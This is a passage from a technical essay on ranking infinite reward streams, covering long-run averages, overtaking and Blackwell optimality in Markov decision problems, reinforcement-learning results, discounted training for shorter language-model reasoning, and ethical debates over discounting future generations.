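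Nakamura proves that fully additive (linear) scores exist but gives no explicit rule for them. The proof uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, which relies on the axiom of choice or something similar, and Nakamura leaves open whether this is necessary. If full additivity is not required, the lower and upper limits of the running average are explicit rules that each satisfy both lists of axioms on all bounded streams.

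### Whether weakening Pareto is worth it

Nakamura presents his approach as "slightly weakening the Paretian principle" to keep completeness and continuity. In a 2018 article, Jonsson and Voorneveld instead gave up completeness and continuity and combined full additivity with a stronger Pareto condition.

Once the other axioms are in place, replacing strong Pareto with uniform Pareto has a much larger effect than the change of axiom suggests. Because moving rewards between periods makes no difference, a stream that gains 1 in period 1 ties with one that gains 1/N in each of the first N periods. As N grows, the second stream approaches the original in the sup norm, so by continuity the stream that gains 1 ties with the original. The same reasoning applies to a gain of a million, or to gains in each of the first million periods. Every complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity, one-generation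 additivity and continuity must therefore give no weight to any finite stretch of periods, whatever Pareto condition it satisfies.

A planner who ranks reward streams by their long-run average is indifferent between immediate prosperity and a million years of misery followed by the same prosperity. She would also accept the same misery to raise all later rewards by a billionth. Under the overtaking criterion, this second trade is also worth making, but the misery always counts as a loss.

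Indifference to finite losses can also lead to an infinite one. In the factory example, closing for a year to refit doubles every later reward. Refitting in any year yields a long-run average of 2, so waiting one more year never lowers the average. But if the owner waits every year, she never refits and averages 1. Overtaking ranks refitting at once above waiting, because each year of delay loses her 1 unit of reward.

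The long-run average can also fail to distinguish between plans if the world might end. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of this each year, and that rewards are zero afterwards. If rewards are bounded, the expected reward in year t shrinks towards zero under any plan, so every plan has a long-run average of zero. A planner could still compare the plans by their expected totals, which are finite.

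These examples weaken the case for the average as a complete account of what matters. Its strict preferences are fairly secure, since overtaking shares them, but it is complete only because it treats as equal some streams that clearly differ in value. A planner who can tolerate some unranked pairs and some discontinuity has good reason to prefer overtaking. Nakamura's case is stronger for a planner who needs a single robust score, for example because future rewards are known only approximately.

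The average is also more sensitive when rewards recur. Li and Wakker point out that it satisfies strong Pareto among periodic streams. Raising one reward in a ten-period cycle by 1 raises the average by 0.1, because the gain returns in every cycle. They also note that the average satisfies weak Pareto if different rewards always differ by at least some fixed amount, as whole numbers do, because gains then cannot shrink toward zero.

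The average still depends on the order of the periods. In *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime*, Pivato (2023) considers a population spread over an infinite universe. He replaces the order of periods with ever larger regions of space and time and averages the utility of the people inside them. He assumes that once a region is large enough, enlarging it by a fixed distance adds only a negligible share of people. The average then does not depend on the observer's position or velocity, much as the long-run average of a stream does not depend on when the planner starts counting.

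## Patient choice in finite Markov decision problems

The streams that cause the most trouble for the overtaking criterion and the long-run average, such as Diamond's streams and the doubling blocks, never settle into a pattern. No fixed policy in a Markov decision problem with finitely many states and actions produces expected rewards like these. If a planner only has to compare the streams that such policies produce, an explicit ranking can be complete and still satisfy strong Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity.

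### Streams that settle into a cycle

A fixed policy assigns one action to each state and never changes. (It is usually called a "stationary policy", but it is unrelated to the stationarity condition on rankings.) Suppose first that nothing is random. An agent moving among ten states must return to one of them within ten periods. It then repeats the same actions and receives the same rewards, so its reward stream is a finite opening followed by an endless cycle.

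When transitions are random, expected rewards can approach a cycle without reaching it. Suppose a machine pays 1 per period until it breaks, with a 10 per cent chance of breaking after each period. Its expected rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which shrink towards zero and total 10. Jonsson uses a standard theorem about non-negative matrices to show that, under any fixed policy in a finite problem, expected rewards approach a cycle exponentially fast. Each stream is therefore the sum of a periodic stream and a stream with a finite total. In the factory example, refitting gives (0, 2, 2, …), which is (2, 2, 2, …) plus (−2, 0, 0, …).

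Every stream of this kind has a long-run average, which equals its average over one cycle. If two streams have the same average, one stream's cumulative lead over the other also approaches a cycle, because a stretch containing whole cycles of both adds nothing to the lead. The lead therefore has a well-defined long-run average, even if it oscillates forever.

### The prompt and delayed streams

The prompt stream (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and the delayed stream (c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) come from a three-state problem that Jonsson adapted from a 1968 example by Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller. The agent chooses once, in the starting state, and then alternates between the other two states, receiving 2 when it leaves one and 0 when it leaves the other. It can either collect 2 and enter this cycle just before a 0, or collect c and enter just before a 2.

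With discount factor β, the prompt stream is worth P = 2 + 2β² + 2β⁴ + … = 2/(1 − β²), and the delayed stream is worth c + βP. The prompt stream's advantage is therefore (1 − β)P − c = 2/(1 + β) − c.

| Criterion | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | Both streams average 1 | Tie for every c |
| Overtaking criterion | The prompt stream's lead alternates between 2 − c and −c | Prompt if c ≤ 0, delayed if c ≥ 2, unranked in between |
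| Average overtaking | The prompt stream's lead averages 1 − c | Prompt if c < 1, delayed if c > 1, tie if c = 1 |
| Discounted sum | The prompt stream's advantage is 2/(1 + β) − c | Prompt if c < 2/(1 + β), delayed if c is larger, tie if they are equal |

With β = 0.9, the discounted sum is larger for the prompt stream whenever c is below about 1.053. Under average overtaking the threshold is 1, so the two criteria rank the streams differently when c is 1.05. Raising β narrows the range of c over which they differ, but for any β below 1 a discounting agent still makes the less patient choice when c is between 1 and 2/(1 + β), so no single discount factor is close enough to 1 for every problem. If c is 1.001, the agent chooses the delayed stream only if β is above about 0.998, and if c is 1.000001, only if β is above about 0.999998.

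### Letting the discount factor approach 1

A planner can ask what happens as the discount factor β approaches 1, instead of choosing a single value for it. David Blackwell proposed two ways of doing this in 1962, and Arthur Veinott added average overtaking in 1966.

- Blackwell optimality: a policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted sum, from every starting state, for every β above some level below 1.
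- 1-optimality: stream x is at least as good as stream y if the discounted sum of their differences has a lower limit of zero or more as β approaches 1.
- Average overtaking: x is at least as good as y if the running average of x's lead has a lower limit of zero or more.

A policy is optimal under 1-optimality or average overtaking if, from every starting state, its stream is at least as good as that of every other policy.

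Blackwell optimality and 1-optimality differ when c = 1. The prompt stream's advantage is then (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is about 0.053 when β is 0.9 and 0.005 when β is 0.99. This advantage is positive for every β below 1, so only the prompt choice is Blackwell optimal. But it shrinks to zero as β approaches 1, so both choices are 1-optimal.

Blackwell optimality is slightly impatient. It ranks (1, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, …), because the first stream's discounted sum is larger by 1 − β at every discount factor β. 1-optimality ranks the two streams equally, as finite anonymity requires.

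The criteria differ in how much of a policy's discounted value they take into account. In a finite problem, this value has the form

gain/(1 − β) + bias + a remainder that vanishes as β approaches 1.

The gain is the long-run average, and the bias measures how much better or worse the stream does than a constant stream with the same average. The prompt stream is worth 1/(1 − β) + 1/(1 + β), so its gain is 1 and its bias is ½. The delayed stream is worth 1/(1 − β) + c − 1/(1 + β), so its gain is also 1 and its bias is c − ½. The long-run average criterion compares only gains. 1-optimality compares biases when the gains are equal, and Blackwell optimality uses the remainder to break any further ties.

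This is why many computer scientists call 1-optimality "bias optimality". *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) defines a bias-optimal policy as one whose shortfall from the best possible discounted value vanishes as β approaches 1. Steven Lippman showed in 1969 that 1-optimality and average overtaking select the same policies in finite problems. With infinitely many states, the two criteria can select different policies.

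### Why an optimal policy exists

Every finite problem has a fixed policy that is Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, set out a proof:

1. From any starting state, the discounted value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in β.
2. The difference between two such values is also a ratio of polynomials. It is either zero for every β or zero for only finitely many values of β.
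3. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many fixed policies. So there is a last discount factor at which any two policies change places.
4. For every discount factor, some fixed policy is optimal. A policy that is optimal for one discount factor above the last change remains optimal for all higher ones.

In Jonsson's problem, the advantage 2/(1 + β) − c is zero only at β = 2/c − 1, so the agent changes its choice at most once as β approaches 1. For general streams the choice may keep changing, as it does when the agent compares the discounted values of the doubling blocks and (½, ½, ½, …).

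A Blackwell-optimal policy is also 1-optimal and has the highest long-run average reward, so every finite problem has an optimal policy under each of these criteria. However, some finite problems have no overtaking-optimal policy. These include problems whose rewards alternate regularly, but Jonsson also cites some in which chance keeps moving the agent among all the states.

The existence proof depends on evaluating chance by expected reward. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, consider an agent that also cares about how much its total reward varies. Discounting makes later rewards smaller, so the agent becomes closer to risk-neutral about them. Its best action in a given state can therefore depend on the date, and the planner no longer has a finite list of policies to compare. They report a weaker result for problems where every state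 can follow every other in one step. For any given period, if β is close enough to 1, the rule that the optimal discounted policy uses in that period is optimal for the risk-sensitive long-run average when used forever.

### Jonsson's axioms

Agreement between limits of discounting and running averages is reassuring, but it doesn't show that a patient planner must accept either. Jonsson derives average overtaking from five conditions on a ranking:

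- Strong Pareto.
- Finite anonymity.
- Consistency, in Jonsson's weak form: x is at least as good as y if it is strictly better whenever both are cut off late enough.
- Stationarity.
- Full additivity: adding any stream to both x and y does not change their ranking.

The overtaking criterion, average overtaking and 1-optimality satisfy all five conditions. The long-run average violates strong Pareto. Jonsson's first theorem states that if a ranking satisfies the five conditions, any policy that is optimal among fixed policies under that ranking is also average-overtaking optimal among them.

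The proof has two cases. If two streams have different averages, the one with the higher average builds a lead that grows without limit, and the five conditions then imply that it is strictly better. Nakamura notes that Jonsson and Mark Voorneveld proved a similar result in 2015 but did not examine streams with equal averages.

When the averages are equal, Jonsson reduces the comparison of x and y to one between a stream and its delayed version. Let L be the stream of x's leads over y. In each period, x − y is the change in the lead, so x − y = L − (0, L). By full additivity, x is at least as good as y exactly when L is at least as good as (0, L). Jonsson and Voorneveld had shown that, for streams like L, this requires L's average to be at least zero, which is also the condition used in average overtaking. In the example, L is (2 − c, −c, 2 − c, …), with an average of 1 − c, so the prompt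 choice can be optimal only if c is at most 1.

A ranking can satisfy all five of the theorem's conditions and still have no optimal policy, as is often the case with the overtaking criterion. Jonsson therefore adds two more conditions. The first is a mild form of continuity: if x is at least as good as y after every positive addition to x's first reward, however small, then x is at least as good as y without the addition. The second is that the ranking must be complete for streams that fixed policies produce. A ranking that meets all seven conditions must compare these streams by average overtaking.

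Another of Jonsson's theorems uses only strong Pareto, full additivity and a "compensation principle" from his 2018 article with Voorneveld, *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*. Under this principle, delaying a stream by one period makes no difference if the agent receives the stream's long-run average in the gap. Jonsson and Voorneveld showed that these conditions lead to 1-optimality for streams that have a finite total or eventually repeat. Jonsson extends the result to sums of the two kinds, which covers every stream from a fixed policy. But the compensation principle nearly assumes the answer, since applying it to the prompt stream directly gives the tie at c = 1, so the theorem with seven conditions is better evidence for average overtaking.

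Full additivity is the condition critics are most likely to reject. It excludes any special concern for bad periods, because adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison can turn a bad period into a good one. This may be acceptable if the rewards are one agent's profits, but is more controversial if they are the utilities of different generations.

Some of the original demands still conflict. Average overtaking violates sup-norm continuity for the same reason as overtaking does. The example compared ever smaller constant streams with (1, 0, 0, …), and fixed policies can produce all of these streams. No score can represent the ranking across all finite problems. For every real number g, (g + 1, g, g, …) must score higher than (g, g, g, …), and both must score lower than any stream with a higher average. Each g must therefore have its own interval of scores, as in Basu and Mitra's proof.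 This difficulty disappears within a single finite problem, because a planner can number the fixed policies from worst to best for each starting state.

### How close to 1 is close enough

Computing a Blackwell-optimal policy directly is complicated. The older methods either work with power series instead of numbers or solve a long sequence of nested equations. It would be convenient to choose a high discount factor and use one of the many fast programs for problems with a given discount factor.

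Grand-Clément and Petrik show that a common version of this idea is mistaken. A Blackwell-optimal policy has a threshold above which it remains optimal, but other policies may tie with it above that threshold. In their example, an agent chooses among (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 6, −8, 0, …) and (0, 8/3, −16/9, 0, …). The stream (1, 0, 0, …) is optimal for every β from ½ upwards and is the only Blackwell-optimal choice. At β = ¾, however, (0, 8/3, −16/9, 0, …) also has a discounted sum of 1, so a program that uses this discount factor could return either stream.

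Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value of β above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. It is ¾ in this example, and 2/c − 1 in Jonsson's problem when c is between 1 and 2. A planner can't find it by raising β until the optimal policy stops changing. They construct problems with only two policies in which the better one changes as many times as desired, at any chosen discount factors.

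They also give an upper bound that a planner can calculate in advance. Suppose that there are S states, that all rewards and probabilities are fractions with denominator m, and that no reward has a numerator larger than R in size. Then the Blackwell discount factor is less than 1 − η, where

η = 1 / (2 N^(N/2 + 2) (L + 1)^N), with N = 2S − 1 and L = 2 S R m^(2S) 4^S.

The proof uses the fact that 1 and any discount factor at which the ranking of two policies changes are roots of the same polynomial. After scaling, its coefficients are integers of bounded size, and two different roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together. The same bound applies if the planner knows only that the probabilities lie within certain ranges and judges each policy by its worst case.

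The bound is far from tight. In Jonsson's problem with c = 1.001, S is 3, m is 1,000 and R is 2,000, which makes η about 10⁻¹²³, but a discount factor just above 0.998 is enough. The bound is still useful in theory because the number of digits in η grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time, without any assumption about how the states are connected.

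The Blackwell discount factor is extremely close to 1 only when policies are nearly tied. If c were drawn at random between 0 and 2, the factor would exceed 0.998 only about once in 2,000 draws. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) study games in which two opponents take turns moving along a finite network. They prove that if small random amounts are added to the rewards, a method that uses discount factors rising towards 1 solves these games in polynomial time on average. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the worst case.

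### Learning a patient policy from data

So far the planner has known the rewards and probabilities. In reinforcement learning, an agent must estimate them from experience, which makes near-ties a more serious obstacle.

Zurek and Chen study an agent that can sample the next state from every combination of state and action, and then solves the problem that its estimates describe. To come within ε of the best long-run average, it needs a number of samples proportional to

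S × A × H × log(SA/δ) / ε²,

where A is the number of actions, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and H is 1 plus the spread of the optimal bias across states. The agent can achieve this by discounting, with a suitably chosen discount factor. Up to a constant, no method that fixes its samples in advance can do better across all problems with a given H.

The formula doesn't contain the Blackwell discount factor, so an agent that only needs a good average doesn't have to find that factor. But the result still has the long-run average's usual weakness. Both choices in Jonsson's problem have the best possible average for every c, so a method with this guarantee may return either one, even if c is a million.

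Yu and Heidt (2026) address this weakness in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, which covers problems where a decision may be irreversible, such as when a robot descends a slope it can't climb again. Their method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. It divides the states into regions where the agent could remain, learns the best average reward within each, and then learns whether to stay in a region or leave it. This eventually yields a policy with the best average reward, though the agent may perform poorly on the way to its final region. Another algorithm therefore estimates the optimal bias from discounted problems and uses it to find a policy that is nearly bias optimal.

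*Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) asks when an agent can know that it has found the right policy. In its opening example, one policy earns 2 per period in the long run, and another earns 2 + θ but does worse at the start. If θ is 0, only the policy with the better start is bias optimal, but if θ is even slightly positive, the other policy is better. An agent that trusts its estimate of θ will keep making mistakes when the true value is 0, because the estimate will often be slightly too high.

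Boone and Tuynman address this by treating small estimated differences as ties and using the bias, or a later term, to break them. Their algorithm's tolerance after t observations is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 observations and 0.01 after 100 million. The tolerance shrinks slowly enough that sampling errors stay within it, but any real difference eventually exceeds it. The probability of recommending a wrong policy therefore falls to zero, even if the aim is Blackwell optimality.

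The agent may still never be able to certify its answer. Assuming that every state is reachable from every other, Boone and Tuynman prove that an agent can eventually stop with any required level of confidence in its answer exactly when the problem has a unique "Bellman-optimal" policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if no action in any state offers a better gain, and no action that preserves the gain offers a better total of immediate reward and expected future bias. The condition is the same whether the agent is looking for the best average, the best bias or a Blackwell-optimal policy.

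Jonsson's problem doesn't meet their assumption, because the agent can't return to the starting state, but the same obstacle arises if the agent can restart the problem and observe c with random errors. When c is 1, the prompt choice is the only Blackwell-optimal one. No amount of data can rule out that c is slightly above 1, in which case the delayed choice would be right. The agent also can't solve the problem by estimating the Blackwell discount factor. This factor rises towards 1 as c falls towards 1, but it drops to 0 when c is exactly 1, because the prompt stream is then better at every discount factor.

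### Training language models to reason briefly

The slight impatience of Blackwell optimality can be useful. Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which takes time and computing power. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) treat each token (a word or part of a word) as one period. The model receives a reward of 1 at the end if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens is worth as much as one after 100.

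Suppose a policy answers correctly with probability p, and its correct answers take L tokens on average. For β close to 1, its discounted value is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − β)(L − 1)).

Ayoub and colleagues prove that every Blackwell-optimal policy maximises the probability of success and, among policies that do so, gives the shortest correct answers on average. 1-optimality would not favour the shorter answers, because it is indifferent to finite rearrangements, such as moving a reward of 1 to an earlier period.

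The discount factor must again be close enough to 1. If one policy is right 80 per cent of the time after 200 tokens and another is right 79 per cent of the time after 100, the more accurate policy is preferred only if β is above about 0.99987. Ayoub and colleagues point out that for a finite set of questions and policies, any discount factor above the largest individual threshold is high enough for all of them. This doesn't extend to infinite families, because the thresholds can approach 1, as they do in Jonsson's problem when c approaches 1.

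In practice, they lower β until accuracy on the training questions begins to fall, rather than calculating the threshold. They discount only the reward for correctness, based on the number of reasoning tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this cut Qwen2.5 7B's average response from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91.1 per cent. On MATH, a harder set, the average response fell from 491 tokens to 385 and accuracy from 64.8 to 64.6 per cent.

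Results for larger models on other tests were less uniform. Phi-4 used 37 per cent fewer tokens on problems from a 2023 competition, and its accuracy rose from 51 to 61 per cent. On a set of olympiad problems it used 33 per cent fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 36.9 to 35.7 per cent. The theory doesn't predict the rise, because a policy that maximises undiscounted reward already has the highest possible accuracy. Presumably, training without discounting either hadn't found such a policy or had found one for the training questions that didn't generalise fully to the test.

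The experiments therefore support discounting as a way to shorten answers, but they don't show that the trained models are Blackwell optimal. They also used models much smaller than today's leading systems. Another experiment, with Qwen3 1.7B, confirmed that β can be too low, since responses kept getting shorter but accuracy fell.

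## Discounting and the case for giving up impartiality

A planner who gives up finite anonymity can keep completeness, continuity and strong Pareto, usually by ranking streams by their discounted sums. Some arguments for discounting concern the mathematics of infinite streams, but others would apply even if the future were finite.

*Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans 1960) showed that a few simple conditions on a ranking function, chiefly continuity, sensitivity to changes in rewards and stationarity, imply a preference for earlier rewards in broad classes of streams. Diamond showed that no complete ranking can be continuous and satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Neither result requires discounting at a constant rate. Weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on also give a complete, continuous ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, because their total is finite.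 A ranking by weighted sum satisfies stationarity only if the weights fall by the same proportion in every period.

### What a discount rate costs

Nakamura notes that at a discount rate of 1 per cent per period (β = 0.99), utility 100 periods from now counts for only about 37 per cent of its actual value. After 1,000 periods it counts for about 0.004 per cent. An endless reward of 1 per period that begins after 1,000 periods is worth the same as a single reward of 0.0043 today.

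*An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (Chichilnisky 1996) gives a more dramatic example. Chichilnisky writes that, at a discount rate of 5 per cent, the world's output 200 years from now has a present value of a few hundred thousand dollars, so preventing the destruction of the earth would be worth no more than an apartment. The arithmetic is wrong. Discounting at 5 per cent for 200 years divides a value by about 17,000, which reduces the roughly $30 trillion that the world produced each year in the mid-1990s to $1.7 billion. It would take nearly four centuries of discounting to reduce it to the price of an apartment. Her point still holds, since even the output of all the years after the first 200 would have a present value of only about $36 billion.

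Her example discounts goods, however, not utility. The economist Kenneth Arrow separated the two in a lecture on climate policy. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, uses the formula

discount rate on goods = ρ + θg.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The remaining term, ρ, is pure time preference, the rate at which utility loses weight just because it comes later. With θ = 1.5 and g = 1.2 per cent, a planner without pure time preference would still discount goods at 1.8 per cent. Arrow considers this part of the discount rate fairly uncontroversial, because we have less reason to make sacrifices for people who will be richer than we are. The rewards in a stream are already utilities, so only ρ conflicts with finite anonymity.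 Arrow tentatively puts ρ at about 1 per cent.

### The chance that the future never comes

As Sidgwick allowed, a patient planner may still discount later rewards for the risk that they never arrive. Suppose that the world has the same chance h of ending after each period, and that rewards are zero once it has ended. To reach period t, the world must survive t − 1 of these risks, which has probability (1 − h)^(t−1). The expected total reward is therefore

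x₁ + (1 − h)x₂ + (1 − h)²x₃ + …,

where xₜ is the reward in period t if the world lasts that long. This is the discounted sum with β = 1 − h, but the planner gives equal value to every reward that anyone actually receives. The world almost surely ends at some point, so the plain total of those rewards is finite, and rearranging them doesn't change it.

This argument supports only as much discounting as there is risk. To justify a rate of 1 per cent a year, the planner would have to believe that the world has a 63 per cent chance of ending within a century. She also can't treat h as fixed if her choices affect it. Halving a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent raises the world's expected duration from 500 years to 1,000, and she would miss most of this benefit if she kept discounting at the original rate.

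If she doesn't know h, each weight is the average probability of survival over the values that h might have.

| Yearly risk of the world ending | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1 per cent | 90% | 37% |
| 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, equally likely | 64% | 18% |
| Anything from 0 to 1 per cent, all equally likely | 63% | 10% |

Long survival is evidence that the risk is low, so in the last two rows the effective discount rate falls over time towards the lowest risk the planner considers possible. The resulting discount weights violate stationarity, but her plans remain time consistent. This is because, as the world survives and she revises her estimate of h, the weights on the remaining periods stay in the same proportion to one another.

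Ord points out that the expected duration is infinite under the kind of uncertainty in the last row. The expected duration for a known h is 1/h, but the average of 1/h over all values of h down to 0 is infinite. The weight after t years is roughly 100/t for large t, and the sum of these weights grows without limit. The expected totals of (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) are then both infinite, as the plain totals were. Weighting by the chance of survival therefore solves the problem only for a planner who is confident enough that the risk isn't close to zero.

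### How much patience asks of the present

Arrow takes another argument for discounting from Koopmans. Suppose everyone lives on a constant supply of perishable goods, and only the first generation can invest. Each unit it gives up yields a small gain in every later period. Without discounting, any sacrifice is worth making, as it was under the overtaking criterion. If the first generation keeps any income, a larger sacrifice would be better still. But a planner with β = 0.99 would accept a loss of at most 0.099 in the first period for a gain of 0.001 in every later one.

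Arrow concedes that this example is artificial, so he also considers an economy in which every generation can invest at the same return. Without pure time preference, the best plan is for each generation to save a share 1/θ of its income, whatever the return, as Ramsey had found in 1928. The estimates Arrow cites put θ at 1.5 or less, which means saving at least two-thirds of income. He calls this an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation. Ramsey also admitted that his rule required much more saving than anyone would normally suggest. Arrow concludes that pure time preference must be positive.

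In this model, however, Arrow's own rate of 1 per cent lowers saving only modestly. If capital yields a return α, consumption grows at the rate (α − ρ)/θ under the best plan. The share of income saved is this growth rate divided by α, or (1 − ρ/α)/θ. With a return of 5 per cent, raising ρ from 0 to 1 per cent lowers saving from 67 per cent of income to 53 per cent. Lowering it to 20 per cent would require a ρ of 3.5 per cent, and the utility of people a century from now would then count for only 3 per cent as much as ours.

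The two-thirds figure depends as much on the model's other assumptions as on patience. A higher θ would reduce saving without any bias towards early dates. If θ is 4, meaning that extra consumption matters much less to the rich than to the poor, the best plan saves a quarter of income. The model also leaves out technical progress, which makes later generations richer without any sacrifice and so weakens the case for saving for them.

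The objection about the one-off investment is harder to answer, because a patient planner still approves any finite sacrifice, whatever θ is. Ord suggests that the solution may lie in limits on what people can be morally required to do. Giving up a large benefit so that every later generation gains a little might be better without being a duty. This leaves the ranking of streams impartial. Discounting is a poor substitute for such a limit, because it also affects choices that require no sacrifice from the present. At an annual discount rate of 1 per cent, a reward of 1 in 100 years outweighs a reward of 2 in 200 years.

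### A right to favour one's own time

Arrow defends discounting with a similar idea. He accepts that impartial morality treats all generations alike, since living later, unlike being richer, is not a relevant difference between people. But he argues, as the philosopher Samuel Scheffler had, that people needn't comply fully with impartial morality, because they also have obligations to themselves. Each generation may therefore give its own utility full weight and give the utility of all later generations the same lower weight, say ½. Arrow finds support in a survey whose respondents valued benefits a hundred years away only slightly more than benefits two hundred years away.

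Unlike the weights in the discounted sum, these weights don't solve the problem of infinite totals. The sum 1 + ½ + ½ + ½ + … is infinite, so a permanent gain of a billionth would still justify any finite sacrifice by the first generation. Diamond's theorem also still applies to streams with the same first reward, because the ranking is supposed to be impartial among all later periods.

Arrow returns to exponential discounting by asking what successive generations would do. Suppose generation 2 can give up 1 so that generation 3 gains 1.5. Generation 1 approves because it gives both later generations the same weight, but generation 2 refuses because it gives generation 3 half the weight it gives itself, and so values the gain at only 0.75. A generation deciding how much to save must therefore predict what the next one will do with the capital. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak analysed this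 game in 1968. For the utility functions in Arrow's saving model, the outcome is roughly the path that some constant discount rate would produce.

This may explain why a society behaves as if it discounted exponentially, but it is a weak justification for doing so. No generation in the game thinks the resulting path is best, and each would like its successors to be more patient.

Arrow also cites Ramsey's talk to the Apostles as evidence that Ramsey accepted discounting when he was "in a less moral mode". If Ramsey was expressing a personal discount rate, as Dasgupta believes, the talk does not support discounting other people's utility. A right to favour the present is easier to defend for a single agent, because the person who loses later is the one who made the choice, though Sidgwick would still have required her to give a reason for it.

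### Whether infinity should affect finite choices

Sidgwick and Ramsey objected to pure time preference because the date of an experience doesn't change its worth. Parfit (1981), writing about energy policy, also argued that a social discount rate is unjustified. Arrow calls Koopmans's theorem a "crushing answer" to such views, though he also quotes Koopmans as having an ethical preference for neutrality between generations. Koopmans derives impatience from other conditions, so his theorem gives a planner a reason to be impatient only if she is more confident of those conditions than of impartiality.

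Ord objects to changing how we compare finite benefits to avoid problems with infinite ones. Suppose that every period has the same reward, and a planner can add either 1 to the present period or 2 to a period 100 years away. Any ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity favours the later benefit. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the later benefit is worth only 0.73 today, so a planner who discounts chooses the smaller one. The two streams differ in only two periods, so she could have compared them without an infinite sum. Ord considers it rash to revise such choices when tools such as hyperreal sums may handle the infinite cases.

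This is a good reply to someone who discounts only to keep totals finite. It is less effective against someone who insists on a complete and continuous ranking, because Diamond's theorem shows that any such ranking that satisfies strong Pareto must violate impartiality in some finite comparisons too. Even then, the theorem doesn't determine how large the discount rate should be. Every β between 0 and 1 meets the formal conditions, so they don't favour a rate of 1 per cent over a billionth of 1 per cent.

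### A separate weight for the far future

Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, replaces impartiality with two conditions that rule out extreme forms of bias:

- No dictatorship of the present: a ranking must not be such that, for every strict preference, there is a date after which no change in rewards could reverse it.
- No dictatorship of the future: a ranking must not be such that every strict preference would survive any change to the rewards of finitely many early periods.

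The discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.99, a stream whose discounted sum is higher than another's by 1 will still rank higher however the rewards in either stream are changed after about period 530. The long-run average is a dictatorship of the future, because the rewards in any finite stretch of periods do not affect it.

Chichilnisky calls a ranking function "sustainable" if it meets both conditions and satisfies strong Pareto. One example is

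(1 − w)(1 − β)(x₁ + βx₂ + β²x₃ + …) + w × (long-run average of x),

where w is between 0 and 1. As before, the factor 1 − β turns the discounted sum into a weighted average. If a stream has no long-run average, the planner can use the lower limit of its running average. With w = ½ and β = 0.99, replacing all rewards in (1, 1, 1, …) after period 1,000 with zeros cuts the score by half, whereas the discounted part falls by only 0.004 per cent.

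This ranking is complete and sup-norm continuous, but it violates finite anonymity because it ranks (1, 0, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, …). It also violates stationarity. With w = ½ and β = 0.9, a stream of ten 1s followed by zeros scores 0.326, while a constant stream of 0.32 scores 0.32. Adding a 0 to the front of both streams changes their scores to 0.293 and 0.304, which reverses their order.

The compromise does little for any particular future generation. People in period 1,001 still count for only 0.004 per cent as much as people in period 1, because the far-future part gives no weight to any single period.

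A planner may also have no best plan. In the factory example, suppose the owner has β = 0.4 and w = ½. Refitting at once scores 1.4, refitting after one period scores 1.46, and refitting after two scores 1.484. Further delay brings the score closer to 1.5, but never refitting scores only 1. Waiting always raises the discounted part of the score, while the far-future part depends only on whether she eventually refits.

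In other problems, the far-future part makes no difference. Under every plan for dividing Gale's cake, the slices shrink to nothing, so the discounted part alone determines which plan is best. Chichilnisky reports a proof of this by the economist Geoffrey Heal. Heal also found that the best plan leaves some of the resource unused if people benefit from the remaining stock as well as from what they consume.

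### Discounting by rank instead of date

In 2012, Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim proposed keeping finite anonymity and discounting each reward by its rank. Their rank-discounted utilitarianism sorts the rewards from lowest to highest and gives them weights of 1, β, β², and so on. The streams (1, 3, 4, 4, …) and (3, 1, 4, 4, …) therefore have the same score.

If rewards never fall over time, ranking them by size gives the same order as ranking them by date, so the criterion agrees with the discounted sum. Later generations then count for less because they are better off. If they are worse off, for example because of climate damage, they count for more.

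The criterion is complete and sup-norm continuous, but it breaks strong Pareto. In (2, 1, 1, …), the infinitely many ones take up all the ranks, leaving no weight for the 2, so the stream ties with (1, 1, 1, …). More generally, the criterion treats any reward above the stream's lower limit as equal to that limit. This means (1, ½, ⅓, …) ties with (0, 0, 0, …), which breaks weak Pareto too.

Stationarity also fails, as it must under Asheim and colleagues' theorem on anonymous ranking functions. With β = ½ and scores scaled so that a constant stream of c scores c, the stream (0, 2.1, 2.1, …) scores 1.05 and ranks above (1, 1, 1, …), which scores 1. If the planner adds a 1 to the front of both streams, the first scores only 0.775 and ranks below the second, which still scores 1.

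Rank discounting limits the sacrifices of a poor first generation without favouring early dates. If every generation starts at 1 and the first gives something up to raise all later ones by 0.001, the first becomes the worst-off. With β = 0.99, the planner again accepts a loss of at most 0.099. But if the first generation starts at 2 and all the others at 1, lowering the first generation's reward to 1 leaves the score unchanged, even though it benefits no one.

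## What the theorems mean for agents that maximise reward

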